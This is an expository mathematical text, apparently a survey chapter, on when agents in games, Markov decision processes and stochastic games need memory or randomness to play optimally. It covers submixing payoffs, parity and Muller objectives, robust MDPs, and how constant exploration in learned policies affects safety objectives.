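Forbidding memory makes Muller games easier to decide, because an algorithm can guess the agent's table and then check every remaining path, but forbidding memory makes the problem harder for several Büchi objectives. Suppose an agent on its own has to visit two vertices s and t infinitely often. With memory, it only needs a path from s to t and another back. Without memory, it has to repeat a simple cycle, so the two paths can't share any other vertex, and deciding whether two such paths exist is NP-complete.

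The second row shows that a memoryless opponent can also make the agent's problem harder. The agent never needs memory for this objective against an unrestricted opponent, but to exploit a memoryless one it may have to learn and remember how the opponent acts in each state.

Kupferman and Shenwald also consider games where the agent has several objectives and its reward depends on which combination of them it achieves. When both players are memoryless, deciding whether the agent can reach a given reward is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both Büchi and reachability objectives. They also propose a more general game in which each player has its own limit on memory states. Many of their algorithms still work in this game, but they conjecture that Streett games become harder to decide when the agent's limit is higher than the opponent's.

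## What changes when the environment is random?

When transitions are random, a policy determines a probability distribution over runs instead of a single run. The agent therefore maximises the expected value of a payoff function or, for an objective, the probability of meeting it. The second is a special case of the first, with payoff 1 for runs that meet the objective and 0 for those that don't.

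The two aims can conflict even when they use the same rewards. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain long-run average of 1 and a fair gamble between averages of 0 and 3. If it maximises the expected average, it should gamble, because the gamble's expected average is 1.5, but if it maximises the probability that the average is positive, it should take the certain 1.

In a stochastic game, the environment contains both chance and an opponent. Each state belongs to one player, whose action there determines the probabilities of the next state. Martin proved that such a game has a value for every bounded Borel-measurable payoff, which covers all the payoffs discussed here.

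### A target that needs memory only because of chance

Suppose a robot first receives a payment of 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2. Either way it arrives in the same state, where it can take a certain payment of 1 or a fair gamble on 0 or 3. After that, all payments are 0. The robot succeeds if its total is at least 3. Its chance of success depends on the first payment as follows:

| First payment | Take the 1 | Gamble |
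|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

A robot that remembers the first payment takes the 1 after a 2 and gambles after a 0, so it succeeds with probability ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 3/4. Without memory, each action has an overall success probability of 1/2, so randomising between them also gives 1/2.

When nothing is random, the agent can meet the same kind of target without memory, at least if rewards stop after a bounded number of moves. Each continuation then adds a fixed amount, and the one that adds the most is best whatever the total so far, because it reaches the target if any continuation does. Against an opponent, the agent aims for the largest further total it can guarantee, which doesn't depend on the past either. When the environment is random, the agent has to compare gambles, and here the better gamble depends on the past, so the preference is no longer monotone.

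The target causes the difficulty. A robot that maximised its expected total would gamble regardless of the first payment, because the gamble is worth 1.5 on average and the first payment adds the same amount to both options.

*Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2018) describes a more extreme example due to Florian Horn. The agent succeeds if the largest priority that ever occurs is even, even if it occurs only once. On finite arenas without chance, both players can play this game optimally with positional strategies. In Horn's example, renumbered so that even priorities are good, the agent chooses at every step whether to idle, which gives priority 1, or try, which gives priority 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best plan is to try once and then idle, which succeeds with probability 1/2. But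 an agent without memory either never tries, so that only priority 1 occurs, or has a fixed positive chance of trying at every step and eventually draws a 3. Its probability of success is therefore 0, whether or not it randomises.

### Submixing payoffs

In both examples, what happened at the start matters forever. If a payoff is prefix-independent, one further condition guarantees that the agent needs no memory. An infinite sequence w is a shuffle of u and v if we can cut u into finite pieces u₀, u₁, u₂, … and v into v₀, v₁, v₂, … so that w = u₀v₀u₁v₁u₂v₂…. A payoff f is submixing if

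f(w) ≤ max(f(u), f(v)) for every shuffle w of u and v.

Gimbert proved in 2007 that if a payoff is prefix-independent and submixing, the agent has an optimal positional policy in every finite MDP. Gimbert and Kelmendi extended this to two-player stochastic games with finitely many states and actions, where the agent has an optimal positional strategy but the opponent may still need memory.

Parity is submixing because the largest recurring priority in a shuffle of two runs is also the largest recurring priority in one of them, just as with two cycles joined end to end. "See both a and b infinitely often" is not submixing, since abab… satisfies it and is a shuffle of aaa… and bbb…, neither of which does.

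The long-run average is submixing if we define it as the upper limit of the averages so far. At any time, the shuffle's average is a weighted average of the averages the two runs have reached. If both runs' averages eventually stay below some number, so does the shuffle's.

Discounted sums depend on the beginning of a run, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But we can turn them into averages, as Shapley did, by treating the discount factor as the probability that the game continues. After each reward r, the game continues with probability γ, and otherwise it moves to a state that gives reward r at every step from then on. The expected long-run average is then (1 − γ) times the expected discounted sum, so the same policies are optimal for both.

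The maximum of several submixing payoffs is also submixing. This result applies to unions of parity objectives, such as Rabin objectives, so the agent needs no memory for them in finite stochastic games. Applying an increasing function to a submixing payoff also gives a submixing payoff. An agent that maximises the probability of a long-run average of at least 1/2 therefore needs no memory, unlike the robot with a target for its total.

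The opponent also needs memory in another example of a maximum. Every step gives two rewards, and the agent succeeds if at least one of the two long-run averages is at least 0. Suppose the opponent controls a state with two loops, one with rewards (1, −2) and the other with rewards (−2, 1). If it always takes the same loop, one average is 1 and the agent succeeds. If it alternates, both averages are −1/2 and the agent fails.

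### Why submixing is enough

The proof uses the same kind of induction as Gimbert and Zielonka's for arenas without chance. We divide the agent's actions at a state s of an MDP into two groups, which gives two smaller MDPs, each with an optimal positional policy. We need to show that no policy for the full MDP, however much memory it uses, achieves a higher value from s than the larger of the values of s in the two smaller MDPs.

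We can cut a run of the full MDP from s at every visit to s. Joining the pieces that begin with an action from the first group gives a run of the first smaller MDP, and joining the remaining pieces gives a run of the second. If the agent eventually uses only one group, the run eventually stays in one of the smaller MDPs. Since earlier moves don't affect the payoff, the expected payoff is at most the value of s in that MDP. Otherwise, the run is a shuffle of two infinite runs, and its payoff is at most the larger of their payoffs.

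This doesn't finish the proof, because the expected value of the better of two results can exceed both of their expected values. For example, if two fair coins each give 0 or 1, each coin averages 1/2, but the better of the two results averages 3/4. The proof has to rule out this kind of gain.

It does so using the fact that each of the two joined runs returns to s infinitely often. At every return, the expected payoff, given everything that has happened so far, is at most the value of s in that smaller MDP. By a theorem of Lévy, this expectation converges with probability 1 to the run's actual payoff as we observe more of the run. So the payoff of each joined run is at most the value of s with probability 1, not just on average. The same bound then holds for the larger of the two payoffs and, by submixing, for the payoff of the original run.

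The agent can therefore give up one group of actions at s without lowering the value of s. No other state loses value either, because the agent can switch to an optimal policy for the smaller MDP when it first reaches s. Repeating this leaves one action in every state.

With an opponent, the bound at each return to s is harder to get. The opponent combines near-optimal strategies for the two smaller games and continues each one from where it left off. These strategies must be nearly optimal after every finite history, because a strategy that is good from the start may play badly after an unlikely history. Gimbert and Kelmendi prove that such strategies exist for every prefix-independent payoff. They start with a strategy that is within ε of optimal and never makes a move that lowers the value, and they restart it whenever it is more than 2ε short of optimal after the history so far. With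 probability 1, they restart it only finitely many times.

### Submixing is not necessary

The long-run average isn't submixing if we define it by the lower limit instead of the upper one. The earlier robot patrols for 1 hour, rests for 2, patrols for 4, rests for 8, and so on, so its average swings between about one third and two thirds. A second robot patrols exactly when the first rests. Each robot's average has a lower limit of one third. If we shuffle the two runs by taking one hour from each in turn, every pair of hours includes one patrol hour, so the average tends to one half, which is higher than either lower limit.

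An agent can maximize the lower-limit average in a finite MDP without memory. Let σ be a positional policy that is optimal for the upper-limit average. In a finite MDP, the averages under a positional policy converge with probability 1, so σ earns the same under both definitions. Any other policy earns at most as much under the lower limit as under the upper limit, where it can't beat σ, so σ is optimal for the lower limit too.

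Gimbert and Kelmendi give a different counterexample, the objective that the lower limit of the running total of the rewards is −∞. But this objective is submixing. Each running total of a shuffle of u and v is the sum of a running total of u and one of v, so if the totals of the shuffle fall below every bound, those of u or v do too. Their conclusion that submixing is not necessary is still correct, as the lower-limit average shows. They leave open whether any condition on payoffs is both necessary and sufficient.

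### From one player to two, with chance

In 2005, Gimbert and Zielonka showed that, for games without chance, the question of whether both players have optimal positional strategies can be reduced to games where only one player has choices. Their 2018 paper proves a similar result for stochastic games. If the agent and the opponent each have an optimal positional policy in every finite MDP where only that player moves, then both have optimal positional strategies in every finite two-player stochastic game. Gimbert and Zielonka know of no way to derive either result from the other.

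Their proof picks one state and makes a copy of every other state for each action available at the chosen one. The token's current copy shows which action the player last took at the chosen state, so a positional strategy in the enlarged game can use this information. The copies play the same role as the opponent's bit of memory in the proof without chance.

The theorem covers any preference between probability distributions over reward sequences, including some that can't be expressed by assigning a payoff to each run. For example, we can compute the expected average of the first n rewards and prefer the distribution for which this value has the higher upper limit as n grows. Derman proved in 1962 that a single player has an optimal positional policy under this criterion, so by the theorem such policies also exist for two players.

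This approach also works for the lower-limit average. The argument with σ above shows that an agent alone needs no memory. For an opponent alone, minimising the lower limit is the same as maximising the upper limit with all rewards negated. The upper-limit objective is submixing, so the opponent alone needs no memory either. It follows that neither player needs memory when they play against each other.

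We have to run the tests on MDPs, because Horn's example passes every test that involves no randomness, and we have to run them for both players. A reviewer of Gimbert and Kelmendi's paper conjectured that if the agent needs no memory in MDPs, it needs none against an opponent either. Gimbert and Kelmendi refuted this with a payoff that is 0 if the run eventually consists of even-length blocks of b's separated by single a's, with each block two letters longer than the last, as in abbabbbbabbbbbb…, and 1 otherwise. An agent alone in a finite MDP gets 1 with any positional policy, because this pattern occurs with probability 0.

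The agent needs memory in a game where it repeatedly adds one b or two, and the opponent decides after each addition whether to close the block with an a. If the agent always adds the same number, the opponent can close each block at exactly the required length. With one bit of memory, the agent can instead add one b at the start of each block and two each time after that. The length is then always odd, so the opponent never gets a block it needs.

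### Parity in MDPs and stochastic games

The parity payoff and its negative are both submixing, because shuffling two runs that a player wins gives another run that the same player wins. So neither player needs memory in finite stochastic parity games. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved this for MDPs in 1990, long before the general theorem.

In an MDP, an end component is a set of states within which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other with probability 1. Under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the largest priority in an end component is even, the agent can succeed there with probability 1 by always choosing an action that keeps it inside and has some chance of bringing it closer to a state with that priority. The agent's best probability of success is therefore its best probability of reaching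 such a component, and a positional policy achieves it.

Suppose a patrol robot has to reach a wing of the building where it can dock again and again. A steep ramp takes it there at once with probability 0.8 but otherwise drops it into a cellar with no exit. A jammed door also leads there, and it opens with probability 0.1 at each push and does no harm when it stays shut. The robot should push the door every time, because it will almost surely get through and delay doesn't affect whether a parity objective is met.

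### A score that fades

Some prefix-independent payoffs need memory because they aren't submixing. Dohmen and Trivedi (2021), in *Discounting the Past*, study one that models an evaluator who gradually forgets, such as voters who judge a politician mainly by recent events. After each step, the score is the latest reward plus γ times the previous score:

sₙ = rₙ + γsₙ₋₁, with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

The scores needn't converge, so we can define the payoff as their lower limit. With γ = 1/10, the rewards 2, 1, 200, 100, repeated forever, give a payoff of about 2.4, and so do the rewards 200, 100, 2, 1. We can shuffle these two sequences into 200, 2, 100, 1, repeated forever, which gives about 11.2. The payoff is higher because a large reward now comes just before each small one, so the score doesn't fall as low.

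This payoff can require unbounded memory even in a game without chance. Let γ = 1/2, and suppose the opponent, who wants a low payoff, controls a state where it can take either a loop with reward −1 or a two-step round trip with rewards −2 and then 4. If it always takes the loop, the score tends to −2. If it always makes the round trip, the score alternates between values close to 0 and 4, so the payoff is 0. But if it takes the loop many times before making the round trip, the score is close to −2 when the trip begins, and the first step lowers it to about −2 + ½ · (−2) = −3.

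Ten loops before each trip give a payoff of about −2.998. To get exactly −3, a deterministic strategy has to take more and more loops before each trip, which it can't do with finite memory. A memoryless randomised strategy can get −3 in this example, although Dohmen and Trivedi argue that such strategies fail too. If the opponent tosses a coin at each visit, arbitrarily long series of loops followed by a trip occur infinitely often with probability 1, so the payoff is −3.

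Memory becomes unnecessary if we average the scores over time instead of taking their lower limit. Each reward r adds r to the current score, γr to the next, γ²r to the one after, and so on, for a total of r/(1 − γ). The long-run average of the scores is therefore the ordinary average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the same strategies are optimal for both. In the example, the average reward is −1 for the loop and 1 for the trip, so the opponent always takes the loop, which gives an average score of −2. Similarly, the discounted sum of the scores with discount factor λ is the ordinary discounted sum of the rewards divided by 1 − γλ.

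### Infinitely many states

In a parity game on an infinite arena without chance, whichever player can win can do so with a positional strategy. With chance, this fails even for a single agent with a Büchi objective. Suppose that after n minutes of preparing for a trip, a robot can set out or keep preparing. If it sets out, it breaks down for good with probability 1/2ⁿ, and otherwise it docks and starts preparing for the next trip. Its Büchi objective is to dock infinitely often. Each possible number of minutes is a separate state, so there are infinitely many states, though the robot never has more than two actions.

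If the robot prepares for k minutes before the first trip, k + 1 before the second, and so on, the probability that it ever breaks down is less than

1/2ᵏ + 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵏ⁺² + … = 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

With k = 5, it succeeds with probability above 15/16. Larger values of k bring this as close to 1 as we like, but no policy reaches 1, because even the first trip carries some risk. With finite memory, the robot can start its preparations in only finitely many memory states. From each, it has a fixed positive chance of breaking down on the next trip or of never setting out. Its probability of success is therefore 0, even if it randomises.

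Objectives typically need either no memory or infinite memory. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) studies parity objectives with a bounded number of priorities in MDPs with countably many states. For some of these objectives, there is a positional optimal policy whenever an optimal policy exists. For the others, optimal policies require infinite memory, even if they can randomise. Policies that come within any given ε of the optimum also need either no memory or infinite memory, depending on the objective.

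*Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) shows that the infinite memory can take a simple form. For parity objectives in general, a policy that knows the current state, the number of steps so far and one extra bit can come within any ε of the optimum. Such a policy can also be optimal if an optimal policy exists. The robot above needs only the step count. It can set out once it has prepared for at least c + 2 log₂ t minutes, where t is the number of steps so far. Its risk on that trip is at most 1/(2ᶜt²), and these risks add up to less than 2/2ᶜ.

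Other infinite MDPs need no memory because of their structure. *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2009) studies MDPs that combine finitely many states with a counter that can grow without limit, such as the length of a queue or a gambler's wealth. If the counter can also go below zero and the agent wants its upper limit to be infinite, there is an optimal positional policy that depends only on the finite part of the state. This agrees with Gimbert's theorem, because the counter is a running total, and the objective of making a running total's upper limit infinite is prefix-independent and submixing.

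The problem is harder when the process stops once the counter reaches zero. If the agent can make the counter reach zero with probability 1, it can do so with a policy that ignores the counter, but if the best probability is below 1, there may be no optimal policy that ignores it. If the counter has to reach zero in one of several selected states, there may be no optimal policy at all, even when the agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1.

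### Uncertain probabilities

Designers often have only estimates of transition probabilities from data, so a robust MDP gives each state-action pair a set of possible distributions over the next state. After seeing the agent's action, an adversarial environment picks a distribution from this set, and may pick a different one each time. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that the agent and the environment both have optimal positional policies for parity objectives if linear inequalities define these sets.

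Such a set is a polytope, like a polygon or a cube, and every distribution in it can be produced by choosing among its corners at random. If the robot slips with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the corners are the distributions with slip probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. The proof replaces the environment's choice with an opponent that chooses a corner. This gives a finite stochastic parity game with the same values, and positional strategies in the game become positional policies in the robust MDP.

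Whether the environment needs memory can depend on whether the set of probabilities it may choose from includes its boundary. Suppose the environment may choose any probability greater than 0 and at most 1/2 that a jammed door opens when the robot pushes it. If it always chooses the same probability, the robot eventually gets through almost surely. If it chooses 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the door stays shut forever with positive probability, but the environment has to remember how often the robot has pushed. If probability 0 is also allowed, the environment can keep the door shut without memory.

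A polytope can have exponentially many corners, so the game may be too large to build. Asadi and colleagues avoid this by applying a version of strategy improvement directly to the inequalities. It first looks for an action whose worst-case expected value is higher than the state's current value. This check alone can miss improvements. Suppose the robot can idle with priority 1 or go to the dock, with priority 2, and come back. If it currently idles forever, both places have value 0, so the first check finds no gain in going to the dock. The algorithm therefore also checks whether the agent can succeed almost surely by staying among states of equal value, and here it finds the round trip to the dock.

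On two benchmarks where each action has many possible outcomes, the new algorithm was roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as the corner method on the largest problems the corner method could solve. On a grid world with at most three outcomes per action, the corner method was about ten times as fast as the new algorithm. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given probability of success is at least as hard as the same problem for ordinary stochastic parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

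## Can random choice replace memory, and what does constant randomness break?

On the vertex with loops a and b, an agent can choose a loop at every step by tossing a fair coin. The next n tosses all give a with probability 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so at any point b will come up again with probability 1. The same holds for a, so the agent sees both colours infinitely often with probability 1. This strategy needs no memory, and it also works with a biased coin as long as both sides can come up. It succeeds almost surely rather than surely, because the run aaaa… is still possible even though it has probability 0. An agent that uses one bit of memory to alternate between the loops succeeds surely.

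The two strategies also differ over finite stretches. The alternating agent sees b at every second step. The coin-flipping agent has a 1/1,024 chance of seeing no b in the next ten steps, so in an endless run, gaps of ten steps, or of any greater length, occur infinitely often.

### Sure success or probability 1?

The opponent in synthesis represents the worst case, as Randour explains in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). The model assigns no probabilities to the opponent's moves, so the designer can't dismiss any run as unlikely and requires sure success.

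Sure success is a less useful requirement when the environment is random. Chatterjee (2007), in *Optimal Strategy Synthesis in Stochastic Müller Games*, points out that requiring sure success treats every random event as a move by the opponent. The robot at the jammed door cannot surely succeed, because an opponent in place of chance would keep the door shut. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a random environment and uses expected rewards, which runs with probability 0 don't change.

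*Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Guha and Raskin, 2020) studies specifications that combine omega-regular objectives that must hold surely, almost surely or with positive probability. An agent may need both infinite memory and randomness to meet such a specification.

Randomness can reduce the memory an agent needs only if the agent accepts success with probability 1 instead of requiring success on every possible run. Suppose a memoryless randomised strategy succeeds on every possible run. At each vertex, we keep one of the edges it may take and delete the others. The remaining runs were all possible before, so they all succeed, and the resulting positional strategy wins surely. The same argument works for strategies with memory if we also fix one of the possible memory updates each time.

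### When the order of the colours matters

The trade fails for the objective "eventually alternate a and b". Suppose the coin gives a with probability p. Two consecutive tosses then give the same colour with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is at least 1/2 for every p. If we group the tosses into separate pairs, the pairs are independent, so with probability 1 infinitely many of them repeat a colour. The run therefore never settles into alternation, and the agent succeeds with probability 0. With one bit of memory it would succeed surely.

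Choosing between a and b by a coin flip at each step requires no memory and makes both colours recur, but it also makes every finite pattern of a's and b's recur, including aa and bb. These extra patterns don't affect the objective "see both a and b infinitely often", which depends only on which colours recur. The same is true of all Muller objectives, so most results about replacing memory with randomness concern them.

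### Muller objectives without an opponent

Randomising doesn't raise the best probability of success in an MDP. Main and Randour (2025) note in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* that if some policy attains the best probability of an event, a deterministic policy does too. That policy may need memory, but random choice can make the memory unnecessary. Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004) showed in *Trading memory for randomness* that in finite MDPs, every Muller objective has an optimal memoryless randomised policy.

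End components explain why. As with parity, the agent's best probability of success is its best probability of reaching a suitable end component, here one whose states and actions carry a successful set of colours. Once there, it chooses at random among the component's actions, so it visits every state and sees every colour in the component infinitely often, again with probability 1. If two such components overlap, the agent gives one precedence at the states they share, so a run that starts in the other eventually reaches a shared state and then stays in the preferred component.

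For example, if exactly two of n colours must recur and the agent has one vertex with n loops, it can toss a coin at each step to choose between two of the loops and ignore the rest.

### Muller objectives against an opponent

Random choice can fail to replace memory when the agent faces an opponent. Suppose an agent starts every turn in the same hall and goes to room 1 or room 2. The opponent sees which room it chose and decides whether to request help in both rooms. If it does, the agent helps only in the room it chose. The agent succeeds if every room with infinitely many requests also gets help infinitely often. This is a Streett objective with two pairs.

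One bit of memory is enough. The agent keeps going to the same room until there is a call, then switches to the other. If the calls continue forever, both rooms get help infinitely often, and if the calls stop, neither room needs more help.

Random choice can't replace memory here. If a memoryless agent goes to room 1 with positive probability, the opponent makes the rooms call only when the agent is in room 1. With probability 1, room 2 then calls infinitely often and never gets help. If the agent never goes to room 1, the opponent does the same with room 2. An agent with memory avoids this by staying out of room 1 until the opponent makes a call in room 2, but an agent that tosses a coin at every turn can't settle on either room.

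For some Muller objectives, random choice can replace memory against every opponent. Chatterjee and his colleagues proved in 2004 that this holds for upward-closed objectives, where adding recurring colours to a successful set always gives another successful set. "See all of k colours infinitely often" is one example. In the region where the agent can win, it can force a visit to each missing colour from any vertex. If it draws its moves at random, it will sometimes make enough of the forcing moves in a row to reach that colour. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (Horn, 2009) shows that in an arena with n vertices this happens with probability at least 1/(2n)ⁿ from any vertex in that region. So with probability 1 every required colour recurs, and any extra colours do no harm.

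*Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* also gives the exact number of memory states that a randomising agent needs for each Muller objective. The calculation uses the same tree as the one for deterministic strategies. At a successful set, we again add the numbers of the failing sets directly below it, but the failing sets that have nothing below them now count as 1 in total, because the agent can choose among them at random instead of taking them in turn.

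In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to see a and b infinitely often, and if d recurs, c has to recur too. A deterministic agent may need four memory states. For randomised strategies, Chatterjee's earlier bound was three, and the exact number is two. In the first memory state, the agent moves at random, and after each step it switches to the second state with probability 1/2. In the second state, it forces a visit to c wherever it can and then switches back. Where it can't, it plays so that only a and b recur. If the agent eventually stays in the second state, it succeeds. Otherwise it switches back infinitely often, so c recurs, and the random moves make a and b recur.

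The table compares the number of memory states that an agent may need with and without a coin.

| Objective | Deterministic, against an opponent | With a coin, in an MDP | With a coin, against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of k colours recur | k | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly two of n colours recur (n at least 3) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b recur, and c too if d does | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Streett, k separate pairs | k! | 1 | k! |

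For every Muller objective, at least one player can't save memory by randomising. That player is the agent if a run in which no colour recurs counts as a success, as it does for a Streett objective, and the opponent otherwise.

### Averages and running totals

Random choice can save much more memory when the objective includes rewards. Suppose loop a gives reward 1 and loop b gives 0, and the agent must take b infinitely often while keeping its long-run average above 0.99. Such an agent averages at most 1 − 1/k if it uses a deterministic strategy with k memory states, so it needs at least 101 states. A threshold of 0.999 requires 1,001, and each further 9 in the threshold multiplies the number of states by about ten. A memoryless agent that takes b with probability 0.005 averages 0.995 with probability 1.

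This objective is a case of mean-payoff parity, which requires the agent to meet a parity objective and keep its long-run average payoff above a threshold. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, prove that an agent in an MDP always has an optimal memoryless randomised policy for such objectives, whereas a deterministic policy may need exponentially many memory states. Against an opponent, a randomising agent may need as many memory states as there are even priorities, but never more.

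The threshold has to be strict. If the average must be exactly 1, the agent still needs infinite memory, because any fixed probability of taking b is too high.

Bounds on running totals are harder to meet by random choice than targets for long-run averages. Suppose every step gives two rewards, and the agent can choose between a loop with (1, −1) and a loop with (−1, 1). If it alternates, neither running total ever falls below −1. If it tosses a fair coin, both long-run averages are 0 with probability 1, but each running total is a random walk that eventually falls below every bound. A biased coin makes one of the totals drift downwards. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) finds that, for agents without an opponent, a coin can replace finite memory for long-run averages but not for bounds on running totals.

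Gimbert and Zielonka's step from MDPs to stochastic games works only for deterministic policies. The two-room game shows that it fails for randomised policies, since neither player needs memory for a Streett objective in an MDP. Dantam and Mayr construct a more extreme counterexample, a prefix-independent objective for which both players have optimal memoryless randomised policies in every MDP, but the agent needs infinite memory in some games without chance.

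For some objectives, finite extra memory is enough. If a payoff is prefix-independent and shuffling two runs together never gives the agent a worse result than the worse of the two, the agent only has to remember the opponent's last choice at each of the opponent's states. The number of memory states then grows exponentially with the number of those states. Dantam and Mayr prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable, even if the agent randomises and the opponent can't see its memory. Their example requires several long-run averages to be positive at once.

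### Policies that are random by construction

So far the agent has chosen where to randomise. Many learning methods instead use policies with full support, which give every action a positive probability in every state, whether or not this helps with the objective.

One reason is exploration, which means trying actions that currently look worse in order to learn about them. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws uniformly from all m actions, so each action has a probability of at least ε/m.

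Another reason is the softmax function, with which many neural networks turn a score z(a) for each action into a probability:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Since the exponential function is always positive, no action gets probability 0.

Entropy regularisation rewards randomness directly. The entropy of a distribution π is −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is 0 if one action is certain and largest if all actions are equally likely. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

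reward + τ · entropy of the policy in the current state,

where the weight τ > 0 sets how much randomness is worth. If Q(s, a) is the best regularised total after taking action a in state s, the optimal policy chooses a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). It therefore has full support even after the agent has learned everything about its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, pairs this method with quantal response in game theory, where players usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes.

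### Reading success from the closed classes

Once we fix a memoryless policy, a finite MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next. A closed class is a set of states that the chain can't leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. From every state, the chain can reach some closed class within n steps, where n is the number of states. If the probability of doing so is always at least q > 0, the chain is still outside all closed classes after kn steps with probability at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which tends to 0. By the same reasoning, once the chain enters a closed class, it visits every state in that class infinitely often with probability 1.

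With probability 1, a run meets a parity objective exactly when it ends up in a closed class whose largest priority is even. The policy's probability of success is therefore its probability of reaching such a class. For a policy with finite memory, we can apply the same test to pairs of a state and a memory state.

Suppose a robot is in a hall with priority 1. It can go to its dock, which has priority 2, or through a door that sets off an alarm with priority 3, and both lead straight back to the hall. If it always goes to the dock, its closed class contains the hall and the dock, and it succeeds. If it takes the door with any positive probability, even 0.001, the class also contains the alarm, so it succeeds with probability 0.

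If docking has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0, the long-run average falls only from 0.5 to 0.4995. An agent trained on this reward could therefore look almost perfect while failing the parity objective with probability 1.

Which classes are closed depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. Suppose every state of an MDP can be reached from every other. Then every memoryless policy with full support meets a parity objective with probability 1 if the largest priority in the MDP is even, and with probability 0 if it is odd. In such an MDP, a policy that constantly explores therefore still meets the objective "return to the dock infinitely often", but it fails "bump into furniture only finitely often" if a bump is possible anywhere.

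### A small chance of an unsafe exit

For safety objectives, sure and almost-sure success are equivalent, because a policy that is safe with probability 1 is safe on every possible run. If an unsafe run were possible, it would become unsafe after finitely many steps, and that finite beginning would have positive probability.

Suppose an agent has two actions in its only safe state. One keeps it there and gives reward 1. The other, the exit, gives reward 0 and leads to an unsafe state where all rewards are 0 and from which the agent can't return. An ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.002 takes the exit with probability 0.001 at each step. The probability that the agent is still safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, after 1,000 steps and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000. It approaches 0 as the number of steps grows.

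The expected discounted reward is

0.999 / (1 − 0.999γ),

compared with 1/(1 − γ) for an agent that never takes the exit. How much of the danger shows up in the reward depends on γ:

| Criterion | Never exits | Exits with probability 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | about 500 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0 |
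| Probability of staying safe for ever | 1 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, most of the discounted reward comes from the first few hundred steps, when the agent has probably not yet taken the exit. The policy therefore loses only 9 per cent of its reward, even though it is certain to become unsafe eventually.

The same policy can be optimal under entropy regularisation. With γ = 0.99, the regularised value V of the safe state is a little over 100. The exit has value 0, so the optimal policy takes it with probability exp(−V/τ), where τ is the temperature. This probability is about 0.001 for τ = 14.7, about 1 in 22,000 for τ = 10, and about 4 · 10⁻⁴⁴ for τ = 1, which is too small to matter in practice. The probability of staying safe for ever is 0 for every positive τ, but the time until the exit varies greatly with τ.

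An agent can also explore less over time. If it takes the exit with probability 1/(t + 1)² at step t, it stays safe for ever with probability 1/2. If the probability is 1/(t + 1), its chance of staying safe for T steps is 1/(T + 1), which tends to 0. In general, it has a positive chance of staying safe for ever only if the exit probabilities are all below 1 and have a finite sum. But if the probabilities of trying an action have a finite sum, then with probability 1 the agent tries that action only finitely often, even where it is harmless. This conflicts with the usual convergence proofs for Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions, which assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

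If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the agent can keep exploring without this risk. We treat chance as an opponent and remove its attractor to the unsafe states, which consists of those states and every state from which the opponent can force the agent into one. In the remaining states, we allow only actions that are certain to keep the agent within them. The agent can then randomise among these actions for ever, because no closed class it can reach contains an unsafe state.

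## When does a random policy beat every deterministic one?

Tossing a coin can replace memory on the loops a and b, but it does no better than remembering the last move. More generally, randomising can save memory but can't raise the best attainable value whenever an agent maximises one expected payoff, sees the current state and never moves at the same time as an opponent. Randomising can raise that value when the agent has several payoffs to balance, when a memoryless agent can't tell some states apart, or when an opponent moves at the same time.

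### Drawing the random numbers in advance

An agent following a random policy in an MDP could draw all its random numbers before the first step and keep them in a list. For a given list the policy is deterministic, because the list and the history together fix every action. The expected payoff of the random policy is therefore an average, over all lists, of the expected payoffs of deterministic policies. Main and Randour prove this for every payoff whose expectation under the random policy is finite. An average can't be larger than all the numbers being averaged, so some deterministic policy does at least as well.

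That policy may need memory even if the random one doesn't, because a list can prescribe action a on one visit to a state and action b on the next. A random policy can also beat every deterministic one when its expected payoff is infinite. Suppose an agent that stops after n steps receives 2ⁿ. If it stops with probability 1/2 at each step, its expected payoff is ½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + …, which is infinite. Every deterministic policy has a finite payoff, although we can make that payoff as large as we like by choosing a policy that stops later.

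Against an opponent, averaging over deterministic strategies isn't enough, because the best one may depend on what the opponent does. If the players take turns and the environment isn't random, Martin's determinacy theorem shows that randomising doesn't help. Suppose a random strategy guarantees an expected payoff of x. Then no opponent strategy can keep the payoff below x on every run, since the expected payoff would also be below x. By determinacy, the agent has a deterministic strategy that ensures at least x on every run. Random transitions make the proof harder, but randomising still doesn't change the best attainable value.

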